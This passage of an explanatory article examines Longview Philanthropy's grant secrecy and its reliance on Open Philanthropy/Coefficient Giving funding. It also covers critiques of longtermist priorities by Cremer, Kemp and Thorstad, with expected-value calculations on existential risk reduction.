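Most of these problems did not arise with the Center for AI Policy, which was asking why its own application had been rejected. Longview could have explained privately without embarrassing anyone. It may have wanted to keep a donor's preferences or a rival applicant's plans confidential, or to protect the candor of the experts it had consulted. Green-Lowe accepted that funders might have to keep a donor's wishes secret, but he saw no reason to withhold everything else. Staff time is a weak excuse, because Longview had already investigated the Center and could have added a paragraph to its email.

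Longview might have had a more practical reason to be vague. Open Philanthropy gave the Center some reasons in a letter, which Green-Lowe published and criticized phrase by phrase. Other funders may conclude that it is safer to write less. But the Center at least learned from Open Philanthropy's letter that its lobbying record was the problem, which is more than it learned from Longview.

Secrecy is also hard to justify for the Emerging Challenges Fund, which named its recipients and chose projects partly because the public could understand them. Its public reports could have included some of Longview's doubts, though not as bluntly as the internal papers, because a small organization may struggle to raise money after a funder lists its weaknesses. For example, the report on the ARC Evals grant could have noted that the group relied on AI companies to let it test unreleased systems. Townsend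 found that the Long-Term Future Fund published less overall but was more even-handed in what it published.

Confidentiality is most justified for the private funds, which can support sensitive projects, but Longview can tell the public something about those too. In November 2025 a reader of Longview's appeal for donations criticized its Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have feelings and what would follow if they did. The reader expected the fund to pay for unfocused work. Without naming any grantees, the fund's manager replied that about half of Longview's recent money in this area had gone to building up the field and about 40 percent to research, and described which kinds of work most needed to grow. The reader was "somewhat glad to hear this" but still doubted that broad recruitment would do much good.

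## Reliance on a few funders, and the dispute over longtermist priorities

Coefficient Giving works on many of the same problems as Longview and has given it about $20 million for its running costs. Critics of such arrangements worry that a few rich people and their advisers decide which ideas a whole field can pursue. Others would object to Longview's choices however many donors had made them, because they doubt the case for putting the far future first.

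### Coefficient Giving's grants to Longview

In November 2025, Open Philanthropy's grants database, still under its old name, had ten entries for Longview, totaling about $22.3 million.

| Purpose | Amount | Date, where known |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $15,961,273 | October 2024 |
| Operating costs (four grants) | $4,020,258 | Around December 2023; total updated August 2024 |
| AI policy development at the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | $770,076 | |
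| Free research and education on effective giving (two grants) | $595,426 | |
| Nuclear security grantmaking | $500,000 | April 2022 |
| Two events on far-UVC, a germ-killing ultraviolet light | $225,000 | One in 2023 |
| Support for two researchers and early work on a film | $179,557 | |

About nine-tenths of the money was for operating costs, and this support grew over time. Open Philanthropy first listed three operating grants worth about $3.3 million, then added a fourth. The October 2024 grant was about four times as large as those four combined, and Open Philanthropy later raised it by $800,000. Open Philanthropy had probably published no later grant to Longview by November 2025, because the October 2024 grant was first on a list that seems to run from newest to oldest.

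By a rough estimate, the October 2024 grant alone would cover Longview Philanthropy's staff pay for about two years. This assumes that all 35 staff listed on its website in November 2026 earn what it offers a grantmaker, about $200,000 to $250,000 a year. Longview has other operating funders, but it would struggle to replace one of that size quickly.

One of the smaller grants suggests that Open Philanthropy and Longview do not always share interests. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy — Nuclear Security Grantmaking* records $500,000 for two years of Carl Robichaud's work. Open Philanthropy listed no nuclear program among its focus areas, so it was paying Longview to cover a field where it had no comparable team.

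### Influence without instructions

There is no public evidence that Coefficient has directed a Longview recommendation, and Longview calls its advice independent. But a funder can shape advice without giving orders. Staff who know what a big funder likes may drop a doubtful project before anyone investigates it. An adviser who hopes the big funder will later take over a project's costs has a reason to choose projects the funder would like. Grantmakers also ask one another about applicants, so one person's low opinion can reach several funders.

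Donors move through the same network. Longview's predecessor brought Ben Delo to Open Philanthropy, and Longview reports that it has connected three donors with the Giving Pledge and that all three then signed. Taryn Jensen, who manages relationships for the Pledge, sits on Longview's advisory board with the investor Luke Ding and Louis Salkind, who heads a foundation. Such introductions are normal in philanthropy and help newcomers, but a new donor may hear the same few opinions from each organization. At least one overlap has ended, as William MacAskill and Nick Beckstead, both advisers in 2022, were no longer on the advisory board in November 2026.

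Shared opinions make mistakes harder to correct. Suppose five funders each have a 30 percent chance of rejecting a good project. If they judge independently, all five will reject it about once in 400 times. If they all rely on the same source, all five will reject it 30 percent of the time. Five funders turned down the Center for AI Policy, and an outsider cannot tell how many separate judgments they made.

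### Cremer and Kemp's criticism

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) is the best-known version of this complaint. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both worked inside the field, she at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and he at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Their paper, which does not mention Longview, criticizes what they call the "techno-utopian approach" to existential risk. This approach combines three beliefs: that there is value in using technology to move beyond human limits (transhumanism); that the sum of wellbeing should be as large as possible, which favors a future with enormous numbers of happy people (total utilitarianism); and that the best choice is often the one with the best effects on the far future (strong longtermism). Cremer and Kemp argued that few people hold all three beliefs, and that a field concerned with everyone's survival should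 not depend on them.

Cremer and Kemp saw the field's funding as part of the problem. Elon Musk gave $10 million to start the Future of Life Institute, the software millionaire Jaan Tallinn co-founded Kemp's center, and Open Philanthropy gave more than $14 million to Cremer's institute. Wealthy supporters often held advisory posts too. Money can narrow a field even if no donor intends it, because researchers whose views appeal to donors get jobs, train students and advise governments, while others find different work.

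Cremer was blunter when the paper came out, objecting to wealthy donors "and their advisors" steering a whole field. The description fits Longview, though Cremer did not name it. Cremer also wrote that senior scholars had privately warned that people who criticized the movement's leading figures could lose their funding, and that some had tried to stop the paper's publication. Cremer did not know whether their fear was justified. MacAskill replied sympathetically and offered to help fund critical work, though critics would still have to ask for money from the people they were criticizing.

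This is evidence that people feared losing money, but it isn't evidence that any funder punished them. Fear can still keep people quiet, so a funder may never learn what they would have said.

Cremer and Kemp's remedy is harder to apply to an adviser. They wanted a wider range of researchers, and citizens' assemblies to help decide which risks are worth taking. They cited models in which a varied group of problem-solvers beats a more uniform group of individually better ones. Those models assume that everyone agrees on what counts as a better answer, but donors often disagree about that. A citizens' assembly also has no obvious authority over how someone gives away a private fortune. It has a better claim to be heard when the money pays for campaigns to change public policy, since the results affect people who had no part in the decision.

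### More donors, but how many opinions?

Longview replies that it makes the field less concentrated. According to its profile at Giving What We Can, its investigations make projects less dependent on a few funders, and the new donors it recruits can support projects that cannot accept money from existing sources. Longview also helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy.

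FTX's collapse in November 2022 showed why the field needs more donors. With FTX's money gone, Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments, for what it hoped would be about a month, while it decided how much more selective to be. Falling markets, including a drop in Meta's share price, had already reduced what it could spend. A field with many large donors would have been less exposed to one bankruptcy and one family's investments.

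More donors do not necessarily bring more opinions, though. If thirty donors follow one adviser's list, a project the adviser dislikes is unlikely to get money from any of them. Longview's individual clients can refuse its recommendations, but they cannot easily fund a project they never hear about. The finding that Longview's public fund often made fungible grants also suggests that its judgment overlapped with other funders' judgment, at least in the fund's early years.

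New fortunes from AI companies will test Longview's reply. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the seven founders of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, say they will give away 80 percent of their shares. The promised shares were worth $112 billion when the company went public in November 2026. Many employees will also have money to give, though most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* named Coefficient and Longview among the advisory organizations well placed to receive such donations.

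Coefficient, one of Longview's main operating funders, now seeks donors who want to give more than $250,000 a year. It told Transformer that it had become an adviser as well as a funder, so it offers a service similar to Longview's to similar donors. Donors could benefit from a second opinion, but only if the two advisers are willing to disagree.

Anthropic's donors would make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. But many of them would own the same shares, so they would lose money at the same time, and they would have a personal stake in how governments regulate AI. In the republished version of *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) complained that the field's dominant approach suits elites who are adding to existential risk. An adviser to these donors would have to be willing to recommend groups that want to restrict Anthropic, the source of the donors' wealth.

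### Why a small cut in risk might matter so much

Having more donors would not settle whether the money is going to the right problems. The usual case for reducing existential risk relies on expected value, which is the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10 quadrillion people could still live if humanity stays on Earth. On that estimate, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a million would save an average of 10 billion future lives, which is more than the number of people alive today and far more than even an excellent malaria charity could save.

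Cremer and Kemp distrust such calculations because nobody can measure the probabilities well. They also point to Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger claims to be a wizard and offers you 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the promised reward is so large that, even multiplied by the tiny chance that the offer is real, it outweighs the wallet, and you should hand it over by this reasoning. Researchers usually answer that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not tiny. Cremer and Kemp think this answer avoids the problem only for AI, and only if the estimates are sound.

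In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad accepts expected value reasoning and counts future lives as much as present ones, but argues that reducing existential risk may still be worth far less than its supporters think.

The argument starts from a simple model by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose praise for Longview appears on its website. Let *v* be the value of one century of human life, and *r* the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity gains the value of a century only by surviving it. If *r* is 20 percent, humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving one century, a 64 percent chance of surviving two, and a 51.2 percent chance of surviving three. Adding up all future centuries gives the expected value of the future:

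*v*(0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + …) = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = 4*v*

If a project cuts this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, and leaves later risks unchanged, the chance of surviving this century rises from 0.8 to 0.82. Every other term in the sum rises in proportion, so the total becomes 4.1*v*, a gain of only 0.1*v*. Even eliminating this century's risk would add only 1*v*, because the survivors would face the same danger in every later century.

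This is awkward for people who think the danger is both high and urgent. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point gains 0.05*v* if the risk is 20 percent in every century, but 0.5*v* if it is 2 percent, because lower risk means a longer expected future.

Thorstad also tried assumptions that favor the other side. If the value of a century rises in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting the risk from 20 to 18 percent gains 0.5*v*. The gain is 4.5*v* if the value rises with the square of that number, and 60.5*v* if it rises with the cube. The value might rise with the cube if humanity spread through space in every direction, but Thorstad doubts that this would happen soon enough. If the value of a century stayed constant, a project that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would gain about 0.56*v*.

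### Will the danger pass?

Supporters of existential risk reduction can reply that the danger may not last. If the risk is 20 percent this century and 0.1 percent in every later one, surviving this century is worth 1,000*v*, counting the century itself and everything expected to follow. With an 80 percent chance of survival, the future is worth 800*v*. Cutting this century's risk to 18 percent raises that to 820*v*, so the same project gains 20*v*, or 200 times as much as before.

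The gain shrinks if safety takes longer to arrive, as Thorstad's formula shows.

| Centuries at 20 percent risk before it falls to 0.1 percent | Gain from cutting this century's risk to 18 percent |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20*v* |
| 2 | 16*v* |
| 5 | 8.3*v* |
| 10 | 2.8*v* |
| 20 | 0.4*v* |
| 50 | 0.1*v* |

Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and may do better to enjoy the time left.

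Thorstad examines three reasons to expect a quick fall in risk. The first is that humanity may become wiser, but proponents explain little about how wisdom would make the world so much safer. The second comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose economic model has richer societies gaining less from extra consumption and spending more on safety. Thorstad objects that new technology, rather than consumption, drives the most worrying risks, and that countries tend to underspend on safety when the benefits go to everyone. The third is that settlements on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid. But Ord puts all natural risks over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk overall, and an engineered virus or hostile AI could follow people to Mars.

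Thorstad leaves out the reason most relevant to Longview's donors, which is that advanced AI, if people manage to make it safe, might help humanity control every later danger. Thorstad considers this too large a question for the paper. A donor who finds the idea convincing can accept all of Thorstad's mathematics and still expect a gain closer to 20*v* than to 0.1*v*. Thorstad's argument therefore weakens the claim that any cut in risk has astronomical value more than it weakens the case for funding AI safety. Even 0.1*v* is a tenth of the value of a century of human life, and Thorstad accepts that reducing existential risk could still be quite valuable.

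### Benefits for people alive today

Thorstad also writes that longtermism has drawn charitable money "away from areas such as global health and poverty reduction". This claim is about longtermism in general, and Thorstad gives no figures for it. Whether it applies to Longview depends on what its donors would otherwise have funded. It would apply to a donor who would have bought malaria nets to protect children, but not to one who would have endowed a concert hall. Longview has also made substantial grants for global health and animal welfare, according to Giving What We Can, although its two current grantmaking programs cover AI and nuclear weapons.

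Cremer and Kemp add that researchers often rank speculative dangers such as AI above climate change, for which there is far more evidence. They wrote this in 2021, when AI was much less capable. Longview now supports groups that test existing systems for dangerous abilities, so more of the concern about AI rests on things people can measure, though those tests can't show how likely extinction is.

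Longview answers that pandemics, AI and nuclear war are serious threats today, and that protecting future generations "often benefits the current generation as well". A rough calculation supports this. Suppose a $2 million project lowers by one in a million the chance of a disaster that would kill all 8 billion people alive. On average it would save 8,000 of them, at $250 each. If a good health charity can save a life for $5,000, the project would match it by lowering the chance by just one in 20 million. Nobody knows whether a particular AI project can do that, but a donor can ask the question without giving any weight to future people. Thorstad agrees that benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some of this work.

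The case for some types of grant depends less on longtermism than the case for others, and nuclear grants may depend on it least. Ord puts the chance that nuclear war will cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 1,000, but a war could kill many millions of people without causing one. A donor who cares mainly about people alive today might therefore rank nuclear work higher than a strict longtermist would. In biosecurity, far-UVC lamps could reduce ordinary infections as well as help stop a pandemic. AI grants can also appeal to both kinds of donor if a catastrophe could happen within a few decades.

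The two kinds of donor disagree more about projects that would help only a few people survive. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99 percent of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only present lives count, the second war is about 1 percent worse, but to a longtermist it is vastly worse because it also prevents all future generations. A shelter that could keep a few thousand people alive would therefore be worth much more to a longtermist than to the other kind of donor.

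### Supporters disagree about digital minds

Longview's Digital Sentience Fund is harder to justify by its benefits to people alive today, since its main concern is the welfare of AI systems. In a comment on Longview's November 2025 appeal, a reader criticized this fund but endorsed the Frontier AI Fund, expecting it to find AI safety charities that could make good use of more money. The reader held the criticism only weakly and had not studied the Digital Sentience Fund closely.

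The reader wanted the fund to focus more on the far future. The reader thought it should start by asking what kinds of minds might one day be created by von Neumann probes, imagined spacecraft that can copy themselves and spread across the galaxy. From there, the reader wanted it to work backward to what people could do now to make those minds' lives go well. Research on whether today's AI systems are conscious seemed to have little to do with that.

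The fund's manager was also interested in making the long-term future go well, as long as the work related fairly directly to AI welfare. The manager expected to like the projects the reader preferred, but thought broader research and field-building were among the best ways to reach the same goal. Someone in the discussion argued that which minds people create will depend largely on politics, so it would help to have respected researchers and good relationships with decision-makers beforehand.

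The reader had doubts about broad recruitment because they worried that people who joined the field to study present-day AI would never turn to the far future. But the reader had no firm alternative: "I'm not sure what we should be doing now!"
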